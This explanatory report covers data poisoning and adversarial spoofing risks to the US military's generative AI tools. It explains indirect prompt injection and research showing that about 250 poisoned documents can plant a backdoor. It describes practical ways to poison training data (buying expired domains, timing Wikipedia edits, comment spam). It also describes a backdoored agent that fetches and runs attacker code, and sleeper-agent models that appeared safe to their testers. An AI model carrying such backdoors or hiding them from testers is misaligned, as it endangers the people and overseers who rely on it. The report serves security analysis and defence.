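# Data poisoning and adversarial spoofing in military use of generative AI

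## What are militaries adopting, and where can an enemy interfere?

Data poisoning and adversarial spoofing are two ways of making a machine-learning model produce answers that suit an attacker. In data poisoning, the attacker alters or adds training data so that the resulting model behaves as the attacker wants. In spoofing, the attacker misleads a finished model through its inputs, using hidden instructions or falsified evidence. Neither idea is new. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), a reference work of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), dates the first poisoning attacks to 2006 and 2008, against programs that recognised computer worms and spam email.

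Data poisoning and adversarial spoofing are now a wider concern for armed forces because they have adopted generative AI, which produces text, images or software code resembling the material it learned from. Most of these tools are large language models. Such a model learns from a very large body of text to predict the next token (a word or a piece of one), and it composes an answer by predicting one token after another. The US Department of Defense buys its main models from commercial companies, which built them for a general market.

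### GenAI.mil and the Maven Smart System

On 9 December 2025 the department opened GenAI.mil, a portal that gives about three million service members, civilian employees and contractors access to commercial models from their office computers. Google's Gemini for Government was the first model available. According to Perez in *Pentagon Launches New GenAI.mil Platform*, the AI Rapid Capabilities Cell, a unit in the Pentagon's research and engineering office, led the development. The portal replaced tools that the services had built themselves. The largest was NIPRGPT, which the Air Force Research Laboratory opened in June 2024 and closed in December 2025.

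Early use was mostly paperwork. DefenseScoop's *The era of GenAI.mil is here* (2025) cites interviews with current and former personnel just after the launch, who described its use for awards packages, performance reviews, memorandums and orders. One infantry corporal had used the model to help draft standard operating procedures for his company. Others worried about how far this would go, and asked whether a model should prepare the risk assessment for a rifle range or the weather analysis for a drone flight. The department wants to go beyond paperwork, and in May 2026 it set up a 180-day pilot task force to place technical experts in operational units and bring AI into live missions, according to *Pentagon Establishes Task Force to Accelerate GenAI.mil Adoption* (Collins, 2026).

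The number of GenAI.mil users has grown fast, though the official figures are not fully consistent. The department claimed one million unique users by 9 February 2026, according to MeriTalk's *DOD Adds ChatGPT to GenAI.mil* (2026). At the start of July the count was almost 1.7 million (Kelley, 2026, *GenAI.mil records almost 1.7M users, plans new model additions*). On 22 September James Mazol, deputy under secretary for research and engineering, again gave 1.7 million and guessed that half a million of these people use generative AI pretty much every day (Harper, 2026, *GenAI.mil attracts about half a million ‘power users’*). Two days later, a top Pentagon official was reported as saying that more than 2 million people had used the portal in one week (Graham, 2026, *GenAI.mil saw more than 2 million users in one week*). A one-week count cannot exceed the total number of users to date, and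 Mazol's total was the same as July's, so he may well have been quoting an old count.

The starting figure for user growth is also doubtful. Emil Michael, the under secretary for research and engineering, told a conference in May 2026 that the department's AI users had risen from roughly 80,000 to 1.5 million within a year (Smith, 2026, *Pentagon AI User Base Hits 1.5M as Battlefield Integration Accelerates*). But NIPRGPT alone had 80,000 users within three months of opening in 2024 and 700,000 before it closed, according to *Pentagon Brings ChatGPT into Its Official AI Tool Set* in Air & Space Forces Magazine. The growth is still large, though a good part of it came before GenAI.mil.

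Users have also built agents, which are models that can use tools and take several steps towards a goal without a human prompt for each step. By July 2026 the portal supported more than 100,000 agents, according to *Cameron Stanley* (Edwards, 2026), an article about the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer. Many of them may do simple tasks. OpenAI's ChatGPT joined the portal on 31 August 2026, and *Grok and ChatGPT join Gemini in Pentagon’s enterprise genAI portal* (Vincent, 2026) mentions filling in travel forms as one use for custom versions of ChatGPT.

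Grok, xAI's model, joined on the same day. MeriTalk and Air & Space Forces Magazine had described it as part of the portal in February, but Vincent got the later date from officials on the day itself, and in her account Gemini was the only commercial product available until then. Anthropic's Claude, which officials had also promised, is absent. Anthropic wanted contract terms against the use of its models for mass surveillance of Americans or in connection with lethal autonomous weapons. The Pentagon demanded use for any lawful purpose and later designated the company a "supply-chain risk", a designation that a federal district judge ruled illegal in August 2026. Vincent describes the dispute as one over contract terms, though the label could suggest that the models had been tampered with.

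All three products have clearance at Impact Level 5, the highest grade that the department gives to cloud environments for sensitive but unclassified data. The grade applies to the environment that holds the data and does not certify what a model learned from or what it will take in when someone queries it. Classified networks come under Levels 6 and 7. *Pentagon Signs Agreements With 8 Companies for Classified AI Deployment* (Edwards, 2026) reported that in May 2026 the department announced agreements with OpenAI, Google, Microsoft, Amazon Web Services, Oracle, NVIDIA, SpaceX and Reflection to bring their products to those networks. It is less clear whether GenAI.mil itself runs on them. The July article on the chief digital and AI officer described the portal as already operating at both levels, but its list of companies nearly matches the May agreements, so it may have confused the two.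 In September, Mazol still said that frontier models were going to spread to the secret and top secret networks and to special access programmes.

The Maven Smart System is a decision-support system, meaning software that combines many data sources to advise commanders or analysts. The Pentagon's Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office (CDAO) describes it as a tactical platform that fuses sensor data to detect objects in real time. More than 100,000 personnel use it, according to a Pentagon official whom Harper cited in September 2026.

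### Which office is which

The responsible offices have changed names often enough to confuse readers of the sources. The Pentagon formed the CDAO in late 2021 from several older bodies, including the Joint Artificial Intelligence Center and the Maven programme, according to MeriTalk's *DoD Moves CDAO Under Research, Engineering Arm*. In August 2025, the CDAO (2025) announced its move under Michael, the under secretary for research and engineering. On 13 November 2026 the department renamed it the Super Intelligence Office, according to The Vanguard USA's *Pentagon Renames CDAO the Super Intelligence Office* (2026). Cameron Stanley still leads the office, and its programmes, solicitations and partnerships continue.

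The new name does not mean the software is more capable. In September 2026 President Trump ordered federal agencies to write "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence". The new term covers the same technologies as the legal definition of the old one, according to Marine Corps guidance cited by The Vanguard USA. According to ExecutiveGov's *DOW CDAO Rebrands as Super Intelligence Office*, the similarly named Super Intelligence Force is a separate task force under Director of National Intelligence Jay Clayton that coordinates work across the federal government and includes Michael. "Department of War" has been a secondary title of the Department of Defense since an executive order of September 2025, as the Congressional Research Service's *Realignment of DOD's Chief Digital and AI Officer (CDAO)* (2025) explains, but only Congress can change the legal name.

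### How a model reaches its user

Raw data passes through several stages before it reaches an officer, and different organisations often run these stages. Each stage takes in data from another source, which gives an enemy a chance to interfere.

**Pretraining** is the first and largest stage of training, and it mostly uses text and images from the web. Vassilev and colleagues cite an estimate that a model with 520 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in which a model stores what it has learned) may need 11 trillion tokens of training data to make the best use of its computing budget. No developer can commission that much writing, so developers scrape it from a wide range of sources, and anyone who publishes online could plant poisoned data. For example, a publisher of training data may distribute a list of web addresses instead of the content. An attacker can then buy some of the listed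 domains and put up other material for the next developer to download.

The military customer has no part in this stage and usually cannot inspect it. Tyler Saltsman, a former Army officer whose company EdgeRunner AI builds models for military use, complained to DefenseScoop that operators do not know who wrote the source material of most commercial systems, or whether it reflects an adversary's influence. He has a product to sell, but he is right that operators lack this information, because developers of commercial models generally do not publish their training data.

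**Fine-tuning** is later training on a smaller, chosen dataset to shape a model's behaviour or add a specialism. Typically, people first write examples of ideal answers, and the developer trains the model to imitate them. People then compare pairs of answers. The developer uses their choices to train a second model that scores answers, and adjusts the first model until its answers score highly. This data is scarcer and better than the data used in the first stage of training, and it comes from fewer suppliers, who may be the developer's staff and contractors or a large pool of outside participants. Any of them could insert corrupt examples. If an armed force fine-tunes a model on its own records, insiders and whoever supplied those records could do so too.

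Tampering at either stage can leave a **backdoor**, planted behaviour that appears only when a particular word, phrase or pattern, called the **trigger**, activates it. An attacker can also alter a model directly and offer it to others as a ready-made base. Vassilev and colleagues call this model poisoning and cite experiments in which such backdoors remained after the recipient fine-tuned the model.

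**Retrieval** begins when the user asks a question. The software around the model fetches documents or search results and gives them to the model with the question and the developer's standing instructions (the system prompt), without changing the model's parameters. The model receives all of this as one stretch of text, with no separate channel to mark which parts are instructions, so an attacker can hide an instruction in a document. Vassilev and colleagues compare the flaw to SQL injection, a decades-old attack in which a database executes commands that an attacker has typed into an ordinary form.

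On GenAI.mil, for example, Gemini for Government uses retrieval and links to Google Search, which is meant to reduce the risk of inaccurate answers, as Perez reported. An anonymous defence official thought it increased that risk, telling DefenseScoop in December 2025 that Google's product appeared to draw by default on stored copies of web pages, which the official called "catastrophic for accuracy in any context". Users could switch the feature off, but the official thought the average user would not know to look for the setting. Earlier military tools had relied on collections of documents that users built locally for their own purposes. A Google representative replied that the portal uses retrieval across several kinds of media and pointed to a document on how the company curates its index, but did not answer the specific questions.

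This was a complaint about accuracy, and nobody in the article alleged an attack. It matters here because an enemy can plant a document in a web index by publishing it and having the index pick it up, whereas planting one in a unit's own collection requires access to military files or a person who has it. Curation makes the web index harder to poison (the official conceded that Google probably favours authoritative sources), but it is still much easier to reach than a unit's files. Grounding answers in search results probably does reduce invented facts, but it also gives outsiders a way to plant false material that they would not have with a closed collection.

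**Tools and agents** are the last stage. The surrounding software turns the model's output into an action, such as a database query or a web search, and returns the result to the model as context for the next step. Anyone who controls a resource the agent consults can therefore influence what it does afterwards, and an error at one step carries into the next with no person in between to notice it. The potential damage depends on what the agent can access. The Pentagon's War Data Platform is meant to expand that access. CDAO describes it as a way to give agents and other applications standard access to data across the department.

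### Sorting the attacks

Within each type of AI system, Vassilev and colleagues classify attacks by the stage at which they happen (training or deployment) and by the attacker's goal, access and knowledge. The attacker may aim to make the system produce output that serves the attacker (an integrity violation), deny other people the use of it (an availability breakdown), or expose restricted information (a privacy compromise). For generative models, the classification adds a fourth goal, misuse, in which the attacker gets around restrictions that the system's owner has placed on it.

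An attacker of a generative system may control some of its training data, the model itself, or a resource that the model will read, or may only be able to send it questions. The attacker's knowledge can range from full sight of the model and its training data, in a "white-box" attack, to little or none, in a "black-box" attack. An enemy planning against GenAI.mil would probably begin near the black-box end, since Google and OpenAI do not publish the parameters of their leading models. It could still practise on the public versions of the same products, or develop an attack on a model whose parameters are public, because attacks developed on one model sometimes succeed on another.

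The table applies these properties to poisoning, to the main forms of spoofing, and to several other things that people often confuse with them.

| Event | Stage | What the attacker controls | Usual goal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data poisoning | Training | Part of the training data | Integrity; also availability, privacy or misuse |
| Spoofing by indirect prompt injection | Deployment | A document, web page or message that the model reads for its user | Integrity, availability or privacy |
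| Spoofing by adversarial example | Deployment | An input, such as an image, with often slight alterations that make the model misread it | Integrity |
| Jailbreak | Deployment | The attacker's own questions to the model | Misuse |
| Extraction of data | Deployment | Usually questions to the model | Privacy |
| Theft of the model by querying | Deployment | Questions to the model | Privacy |
| Unprompted error | Deployment | Nothing, since there is no attacker | None |

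Jailbreaking differs from spoofing because the attacker is the model's own user, who is trying to get something the owner has forbidden. In indirect prompt injection, a third party plants the instruction, and the user is often the victim. Data can also leak without an attack, when someone enters information into a system that is not cleared for it. Gregory Touhill, a retired Air Force brigadier general who directs cybersecurity at Carnegie Mellon's Software Engineering Institute, told Air & Space Forces Magazine that when this happens, "it's not like you can back away and wipe it clean." Breaking into a company's servers to copy a model is ordinary cyber-espionage, and Vassilev and colleagues leave such attacks to older classifications.

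Two cases are hard to classify. The first is a false document in a collection used for retrieval. Some researchers call this "knowledge poisoning", but it involves no training, so it is spoofing under the definitions above. The distinction matters in practice because deleting the document ends the effect, whereas a poisoned model keeps its planted behaviour until somebody retrains or repairs it. The second case is plain forgery. A fabricated report with no hidden instruction or pixel-level manipulation may mislead a model simply because it would mislead anyone. It still counts as spoofing because an enemy made it to deceive.

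In practice, the hardest distinction to draw is between an attack and an error. Language models confidently state false things even when nobody has interfered with them, and Vassilev and colleagues exclude such failures from their subject. An attack and an error can look identical to the user, so a wrong answer from GenAI.mil is not in itself evidence of an enemy's work. An investigator would have to find the altered training data or the planted input.

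## How much poisoned data does it take to corrupt a model?

Suppose an attacker slips a few hundred documents into a language model's pretraining text, each containing a peculiar string of characters just before a run of nonsense. The string appears nowhere else, so the training text contains no counterexamples, and training adjusts the model's parameters until it predicts nonsense after the string. The model now has a backdoor, with the string as its trigger. The poisoned documents should barely change the model's behavior on text without the trigger.

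Standard evaluation can miss a backdoor because developers mostly test a model on fixed sets of questions. These will not contain a string that an attacker made up, so the test never sets off the planted behaviour. Fendley, Staley and colleagues (2025), in *A Systematic Review of Poisoning Attacks Against Large Language Models*, count preserving a model's results on ordinary inputs, or "clean performance", among the attacker's aims. This does not seem hard to do. Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, planted a backdoor in a model of 6.9 billion parameters and ran eight standard benchmarks. No score moved by more than one percentage point.

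### The experiment with 72 models

Before 2025, researchers usually expressed the amount of poison an attacker needs as a percentage of the training data. Zhang and colleagues (2024), for example, assumed that the attacker controlled 0.1% of the pretraining data. If an attacker needs a fixed share, larger models would be harder to corrupt because developers train them on more text. Under the Chinchilla rule, a common rule of thumb of about 20 training tokens per parameter, doubling the size of a model would double the amount of poisoned text the attacker has to write.

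Souly and colleagues, who work mainly at the UK AI Security Institute, Anthropic and the Alan Turing Institute, tested whether the poisoned share of the training data matters at all. They trained models of 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion parameters from scratch, each on 20 tokens per parameter, with 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents scattered at random through the text. They also trained the two smaller sizes on half and double that amount of text. They ran each of the 24 combinations three times with different random seeds, for 72 models in all.

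Each poisoned document opened with ordinary text, continued with the trigger and ended in random tokens. The aim was to make the model produce gibberish after the trigger, which the researchers call a denial-of-service attack because it makes the model useless to the person asking. They chose this attack partly because it can be measured during pretraining, whereas many other backdoors, such as one that makes a model write insecure code, can be measured only after fine-tuning.

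To detect gibberish, they used perplexity, a measure of how improbable a piece of text is according to a language model. For a text of N tokens it is

perplexity = exp( −(1/N) × Σ log p(token i, given the tokens before it) )

where p is the probability that the model gives to each token. A perplexity of 50 means that the model was on average as unsure as if it had been choosing among 50 equally likely tokens. The researchers had each model continue 300 excerpts of clean text, with and without the trigger at the end, and compared the two. If the trigger raised perplexity by more than 50, the text was already visibly degraded, and they counted the attack as a success.

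The attack succeeded at every model size with 250 poisoned documents but failed with 100. With 250, the trigger raised perplexity by more than 200 by the end of training. Anthropic's charts of the same experiment show perplexity starting to climb after roughly 100 to 125 poisoned documents in the 7-billion- and 13-billion-parameter models, and after about 150 to 250 in the 600-million-parameter model. The larger models may therefore have needed slightly fewer examples, which would agree with Bowen and colleagues (2024), who found larger models more susceptible to poisoning.

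The poisoned documents averaged 1,680 tokens, so 250 of them came to 420,000 tokens, about as much text as three or four novels. The 13-billion-parameter model trained on 260 billion tokens, so the poisoned documents made up 0.00016% of its training data. The table shows the same calculation for each model size and compares it with the older assumption of 0.1%, using documents of the same length.

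| Model size (parameters) | Training text (tokens) | 250 documents as a share of the text | Documents needed to reach 0.1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 600 million | 12 billion | 0.0035% | about 7,100 |
| 2 billion | 40 billion | 0.001% | about 23,800 |
| 7 billion | 140 billion | 0.0003% | about 83,300 |
| 13 billion | 260 billion | 0.00016% | about 154,800 |

The percentage assumption therefore overstated the work needed to attack the largest model by a factor of about 600, at least for this behaviour. Souly and colleagues suggest that as models grow, the additional clean text dilutes the poison, but larger models also learn from fewer examples, so the two effects offset each other. However, dilution seems to have little effect even by itself. Models of the same size picked up the backdoor after a similar number of poisoned documents when they were trained on half or double the usual amount of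 text.

### Other behaviours, and poisoned fine-tuning

Because gibberish is easy to teach, Souly and colleagues also tested a behaviour that leaves the output coherent. They used Pythia, a family of open models with published copies from many points in training, and resumed training the 6.9-billion-parameter version from its midpoint. The trigger was meant to make the model switch from English to German. They varied the poisoned share of the data from 0.1% to 5%, and attack success rates were similar after the same number of poisoned examples, whatever the share. They also tested a trigger that looked similar but was wrong. The model sometimes responded to it at first, but further training on clean data soon corrected this and left a more precise backdoor, which a tester would be less likely to find by accident.

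Pythia needed far more than 250 examples when it was fed batches that consisted entirely of poisoned text. Reaching a high success rate took about four batches of 1,024 examples, or some 4,000 in total. The researchers suspect that a model must be adjusted on poisoned data a certain number of separate times, so putting many poisoned examples in one batch partly wastes them. "Near-constant" in the paper's title means that the required number hardly changes as the clean data grows, not that 250 documents will plant any behaviour in any model.

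Souly and colleagues tested fine-tuning on Meta's Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, which anyone can download, and on GPT-3.5 Turbo, through OpenAI's fine-tuning service. The poisoned examples were meant to make the model comply with harmful requests that it would normally refuse, but only if the trigger followed the request. On Llama, increasing the clean data from 1,000 to 100,000 examples had little effect on how many poisoned examples the attack needed. The attack needed more poisoned examples on GPT-3.5 Turbo than on Llama, and the researchers could not say why because OpenAI does not publish how its service works.

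They also repeated the German test on GPT-3.5. Somewhere between 50 and 90 poisoned examples were enough for a success rate above 80%, whether the dataset held 1,000, 10,000 or 100,000 examples. The equation that they fitted to these results, with n for the size of the dataset and β for the number of poisoned examples, is

attack success rate = (2/n)^(0.9^β)

For a success rate of 80%, this equation implies that a hundredfold increase in n raises β by only about a sixth. The equation is only a rough guide, because it puts the requirement at 32 to 37 examples, fewer than were needed in the tests, and the researchers warn that quite different formulas could fit the same points. The learning rate (the size of each adjustment to the parameters) made far more difference than the size of the dataset. With 1,000 examples, reducing the learning rate to a sixteenth raised the number of poisoned examples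 needed from 20 to 90. An outside attacker would not normally know the learning rate, so a cautious one would have to plant more examples than the minimum.

Later work on fine-tuning found similar numbers. *Sequential Data Poisoning in LLM Post-Training* (2026) describes models fine-tuned on 24,500 examples, 4,500 of which taught them to refuse harmful requests. Poisoning 90 of those 4,500 examples (2%) produced an attack that succeeded more than 90% of the time when the trigger was present and close to 0% when it was absent. The trigger was an ordinary English phrase, so a backdoor does not need strange characters that a reviewer might notice.

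### Does the result hold for models of any size?

Much of the press coverage went further than the experiment. TechRadar's *How many malicious docs does it take to poison an LLM?* said that a small amount of corrupted data can disrupt models "regardless of their size". This claim came from the researchers themselves. Anthropic's headline, quoted in Birchtree's blog post *LLMs can be poisoned*, referred to "LLMs of any size", and two of the co-authors, Davies and Gal (2025), wrote "regardless of model size" in a summary published under the paper's title.

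In the experiment, model size made little difference between 600 million and 13 billion parameters. Anthropic itself wrote that it remains unclear how far the trend will hold. Companies rarely publish the size of their leading models, but these are probably much larger than 13 billion parameters. Vassilev and colleagues use the example of a model with 520 billion parameters trained on 11 trillion tokens. In that much text, 250 documents of the same length as those in the experiment would make up 0.000004%, about a fortieth of the smallest share with which Souly and colleagues succeeded. The pattern held across a twentyfold range of sizes and may well continue in larger models, but that is an extrapolation.

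The behaviours were also simple. Anthropic points out that earlier researchers found it harder to plant backdoors that produce insecure code or bypass a model's safeguards. An enemy would presumably want something more useful than output in German, such as a wrong assessment of one unit whenever its name appears. Gibberish could also be useful if the enemy could trigger it at a critical moment.

Finally, Souly and colleagues placed the poisoned documents in the training data themselves, while a real attacker would have to find a way to get them in. According to Anthropic, this was always the main obstacle. An attacker who could guarantee that a single web page would be included could simply make the page longer, so it would matter little whether the attack took 250 documents or 2,500.

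### Getting documents into the training data

For a long time, research on poisoning assumed that attackers could alter training data and studied the damage they could do. *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical* (Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues, 2023) examined whether an outsider could alter the datasets that developers use. It estimated the cost of buying expired web domains to which a published dataset still points. For $60, an attacker could have controlled 0.01% of either LAION-400M or COYO-700M, two collections of captioned images. For $1,000, an attacker could have controlled between 0.02% and 0.79% of the images in each of ten datasets. Older datasets were easier targets because more of their domains had expired.

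Their other method works on Wikipedia, where volunteers undo most vandalism within minutes. Developers usually train on periodic snapshots of Wikipedia rather than the live site, and the program that took the snapshots visited articles in a predictable order. An attacker could therefore edit an article just before it was copied, and the snapshot would keep the edit even after volunteers removed it from the site. Souly and colleagues cite the resulting estimate that an attacker could alter up to 6.5% of Wikipedia's tokens. Carlini and colleagues knew of no real attack of this kind at the time. They informed the datasets' maintainers, who added the recommended integrity checks to six of the ten datasets.

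Wikipedia is only a small part of what models read. Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026), in *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, put it at 0.067% of the documents in Dolma 3, a large public training dataset, although 6.5% of Wikipedia is still far more than 250 documents. They wanted to know whether an attacker could reach the rest of the web by posting comments under other people's pages. (The pro-Russian Pravda network, which some researchers suspect of trying to influence models, publishes whole articles on its own sites.)

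A comment has to pass three hurdles before a model can learn from it, so Graf and colleagues estimated the chance at each one and multiplied:

- 3.4% of the pages in their sample of a web archive carried comments at all;
- in 71.9% of those, the comment was still there after software had reduced the page to plain text;
- 5.5% of the remaining pages passed the filters for format, language and quality.

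The product is 0.13%. At that rate, an attacker who picks pages blindly and wants 250 poisoned pages has to try about 190,000. Graf and colleagues give a range of 100,000 to 1 million, which they consider feasible for automated commenting. By the same arithmetic, an attacker who posted only on pages that accept comments would need about 6,300, provided that the crawler came back after the comments had appeared.

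Both numbers could be too low. To avoid spamming real websites, Graf and colleagues replaced existing comments in saved pages with their own text. On the live web, spam filters and moderators would have stopped some of that text. The researchers also tested only one set of filters, the one used for Dolma 3, and commercial developers do not disclose theirs. They ruled out poisoning through online advertisements because the usual crawlers save a page before its advertisements load.

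### Does a backdoor survive later training?

A commercial model is fine-tuned extensively before release, so a backdoor from web data is of little use to an attacker unless it survives that training. The best-known evidence that backdoors can last is *Sleeper Agents* by Hubinger and colleagues (2024). They deliberately fine-tuned a model from Anthropic's Claude family to write code with security holes or produce a hostile phrase when it saw a trigger, and then applied standard safety training. According to the survey *Security Concerns for Large Language Models* (2025), the backdoors survived imitation of good answers, training on human preferences, and adversarial training, in which developers search for bad behaviour and train the model out of it. Adversarial training sometimes made things worse, because the model learned to recognise its trigger more exactly and so appeared safe to its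 testers.

Hubinger and colleagues had full control of the training, so they showed that a backdoor can persist once planted, but not that an outsider could plant one. According to Souly and colleagues' summary of the work, backdoors were more persistent in larger models and in those that reasoned in a hidden text before answering, and plain fine-tuning on good answers was the most effective remedy.

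Souly and colleagues found in their own experiments that further training weakened backdoors. When Pythia continued training on clean text, the success rate of the German trigger fell quickly at first and then more slowly, so a backdoor from five poisoned batches in a training run of 143,000 still worked some of the time. A long run of clean fine-tuning after the poisoned examples almost entirely removed Llama's backdoor. The researchers also taught the poisoned models to answer German questions in English, as a stand-in for safety training. A hundred such examples cut the success rate on GPT-3.5 to below 30%, and similar training cut it to nearly zero on Pythia. The developer of a real model would not know which behaviour to correct, as the researchers did. Even so, Souly and colleagues say that they have not demonstrated an attack that survives realistic fine-tuning.

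In other results from that period, whether a backdoor survived also depended on the behaviour it triggered and the training that followed. Zhang and colleagues found that backdoors that trigger gibberish survived fine-tuning, while those that unlock harmful answers mostly did not. In *Sequential Data Poisoning in LLM Post-Training*, a later round of clean training on pairs of better and worse answers switched off the backdoor that the 90 poisoned refusals had planted.

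The newest experiment is more worrying. In *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026) poisoned only the pretraining text, then put their models through all the training that produces an agent, including practice on command-line tasks, using clean data. The planted behaviour was to issue a command that downloads a program from the attacker's server and runs it. The models had 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters, and the poison made up 0.1% of 100 billion tokens.

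The attack's success rate depended heavily on the trigger. When the trigger was a rare string of characters, which an attacker would have to place in something the agent reads, the finished 4-billion-parameter agent issued the command on 10.5% of test requests. The rate rose to 92.7% with a kind of file path that would occur naturally on the target organisation's computers, so the attacker would not need to plant it. It was just as high for paths that had never appeared in the poisoned documents. Without a trigger, the poisoned models issued the command in at most 0.06% of attempts, and their scores on ordinary benchmarks stayed within a point of a clean model's.

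Hu and colleagues also compared two ways of writing the poison. Sample conversations in which an assistant issues the command had little effect in the end. With the file-path trigger, they succeeded 3.2% of the time, against 92.7% for ordinary prose that presented the rule as a technical fact. The researchers think later training overwrites a pattern of conversation more easily than supposed knowledge, because clean examples teach the agent how to use its tools without contradicting the false fact. The more effective poison is also less conspicuous, so it is harder to filter out.

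The attack's success rate rose with model size, from 13.1% to 51.9% to 92.7% for the file-path trigger. All three models were trained on the same amount of text, so the extra parameters alone seem to account for the difference. If the trend continued, commercial models would be even more vulnerable, but Hu and colleagues could not afford to test this. Their largest model had 4 billion parameters, less than a third as many as the largest in the 2025 experiment.

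Two details make these figures less alarming. Hu and colleagues gave the agent 32 attempts at each request and counted a success if any of them produced the command. That is reasonable for an attacker who can wait, but any single attempt is less likely to succeed. They also used a lot of poison, since 0.1% of the text came to about half a million short documents. In a single run with 2,500 documents and the rare-string trigger, the success rate dropped to 1.4%. Those 2,500 documents held about 500,000 tokens, slightly more than the 420,000 that reliably taught a 13-billion-parameter model to produce gibberish. Roughly the same amount of poison therefore had a far weaker effect when the planted behaviour was a useful action and the model had gone through its full training.

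### Subtler changes

Poisoning can work without a trigger. A propagandist might prefer a model that leans slightly towards one side in every conversation. Graf and colleagues tested this with pairs of competitors such as Boeing and Airbus. They pretrained models of up to 1.3 billion parameters on text in which short questions and answers favoured one of the two companies, then measured how often the model gave a higher probability to new statements favouring the same company. In the largest model, poisoning 0.1% of the tokens raised that rate from 52.5% to 71.5%, and poisoning 0.001% raised it to 63.7%.

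Clean fine-tuning removed most of the effect. The largest model was at 54.0% afterwards, against 51.3% for a clean model after the same fine-tuning. The smallest models kept about 40% of the original shift and the two largest kept less than 15%, so the effect was less durable in larger models, unlike Hu and colleagues' backdoor, which became more durable with size. This may be because nothing in later training counteracts a rare trigger, while an opinion about two famous companies competes with everything else in the training data about them. The experiments differ in too many other ways to show whether this is the reason. False facts on narrow subjects may also be easier to plant than general preferences. In *Data Security in Large Language Models*, Chen, Zhou and colleagues (2026) mention attacks in which poisoning 0.001% of the tokens was enough to degrade a model's medical answers.

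Bouaziz, Usunier and colleagues (2025), in *Winter Soldier*, went a step further and taught models a response that appears nowhere in the training text. During training, each document pushes the parameters in a certain direction, which mathematicians call its gradient. Bouaziz and colleagues first worked out the direction in which the secret prompt and response would push, and then searched by computer for other text that pushes the same way. In symbols, they looked for a poisoned text p that maximises

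cos( gradient of the secret s, gradient of p )

where the cosine is 1 if the two directions coincide. Less than 0.005% of the tokens was enough, in models of 135 million to 1.4 billion parameters. A developer who searched the data for the planted response would find nothing.

The method is meant for a benign use, letting the owner of a dataset prove that somebody has trained a model on it. The proof works if the secret response, which was only one to five tokens long, appears among the model's 20 most likely continuations. The method also requires knowing the target model's architecture and how it splits text into tokens. As an attack, it is still far from making a commercial model say what an attacker chooses.

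### Which route fits a military model?

None of these experiments used a military model, so applying their results to one requires inference. How well they apply depends on how the armed force obtained the model.

The commercial products on GenAI.mil were trained on **their vendors' web data**. This is the easiest place for an outsider to plant poisoned data, but it also gives the attacker the least control over the result. The attacker does not know which pages the vendor's filters will keep, cannot test the effect beforehand and has no influence on later fine-tuning. Months or years may pass before the model is in use. The attacker then has to get the trigger in front of the model, perhaps in a document that it retrieves, unless military users will type the trigger anyway. Hu and colleagues' file paths show that users can supply the trigger this way, at least in small models. For a general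 office assistant, the most likely result of such an attempt is probably no effect, but an attempt takes few resources, and a state could keep trying for years.

**A contractor's fine-tuning set** matters when a force or its supplier adapts a model to military records or tasks. The attack then needs far fewer examples, between 50 and 100 in several of the tests above, and a larger clean dataset would barely weaken their effect. The attacker needs a person or a company with access to the data. Souly and colleagues mention that an adversary might infiltrate the contractors who supply such examples, but say researchers have studied the feasibility of this much less than that of poisoning the web. This route is probably the more serious one for a specialised model, because the examples enter late in training, when less clean data follows to weaken their effect, and because the attacker knows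 that the model is going to a military user.

**Open-weight models** can be downloaded and run by anyone, which makes them attractive for networks and field equipment with no connection to a vendor's servers. They also allow model poisoning, which Fendley and colleagues at the Johns Hopkins University Applied Physics Laboratory distinguish from data poisoning because the attacker controls the training procedure as well as the data. The number of poisoned documents needed is therefore no longer an obstacle, and the attacker can check that the backdoor works and that benchmark scores look normal before publishing the model under an innocent description. *Sleeper Agents* is the closest experiment, because the people who trained the model also planted the backdoor, and it suggests that a user's own fine-tuning may not remove it. The attacker must still get an armed force to choose the tampered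 copy over the original developer's. Fendley and colleagues note that third-party copies and adaptations are widely used, but a force can close off much of this route by taking its models directly from the original developer and checking that the files are unaltered.

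## Have states tried to poison what models learn?

The best-documented suspected attempt is the Pravda network, a group of near-identical websites that republish pro-Kremlin material in dozens of languages. Viginum, a French government agency that monitors foreign disinformation, exposed it in February 2024 as part of a larger network it named Portal Kombat. The misinformation-tracking company NewsGuard summarises Viginum's findings in *A well-funded Moscow-based global ‘news’ network has infected Western artificial intelligence tools* (2025). TigerWeb, an IT company in Russian-occupied Crimea, administers the sites, and its owner used to work for a firm that built websites for the Russian-backed Crimean government. State backing is therefore likely, but Viginum confirmed only that a Russian company and its directors were involved.

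### How the network works

Software fills the sites entirely with articles copied from Russian media such as RT and TASS and from pro-Russian Telegram channels. It translates the articles and posts them on many sites at once. The translation is often careless. For example, the site aimed at Taiwan spells BRICS, the group of emerging economies, as "BRIKS", following the Russian spelling. The American Sunlight Project's *A Pro-Russia Content Network Foreshadows the Automated Future of Info Ops* (2025) counted 182 domains and subdomains, which make up 97 distinct sites. Most target a country, but others target a language, an organisation such as NATO, or the audience of a head of state.

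The figure most often quoted for the network's output, 3.6 million articles a year, comes from a small sample. The American Sunlight Project, a US nonprofit, picked ten of the 97 sites at random and counted what each published in 48 hours in January or February 2025. The counts ran from 3 articles (Guinea-Bissau) to 1,112 (Serbian), with a mean of 213.4. Multiplying the mean by the number of sites gave about 20,000 articles every two days. The Serbian site supplied more than half of the sample's articles, so a different ten sites could have given a very different total. The researchers thought their estimate was too low because the site aimed at the United States, which was not in the sample, published 3,474 articles in 48 hours. NewsGuard later presented the annual rate as the number of articles published in 2024. The order of magnitude is probably right. *Russia's Pravda network in numbers*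 reports that the Atlantic Council's Digital Forensic Research Lab (DFRLab) and the Finnish company CheckFirst counted more than 3.7 million articles in data taken from the sites.

Some of this material has reached Wikipedia, which most developers train on. In *Russia-linked Pravda network cited on Wikipedia, LLMs, and X* (2025), DFRLab and CheckFirst found 1,907 links to the network on 1,672 Wikipedia pages in 44 languages. Russian pages had 922 links, Ukrainian pages 580 and English pages 133. DFRLab saw signs of a deliberate strategy in this, but many of the links may come from editors who needed a source on a local event and used the one they found. Most of them led to a Crimean news site from the oldest part of the network, and the Ukrainian pages increasingly documented Russian losses, which a Kremlin propagandist would be unlikely to want.

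### Are chatbots the intended audience?

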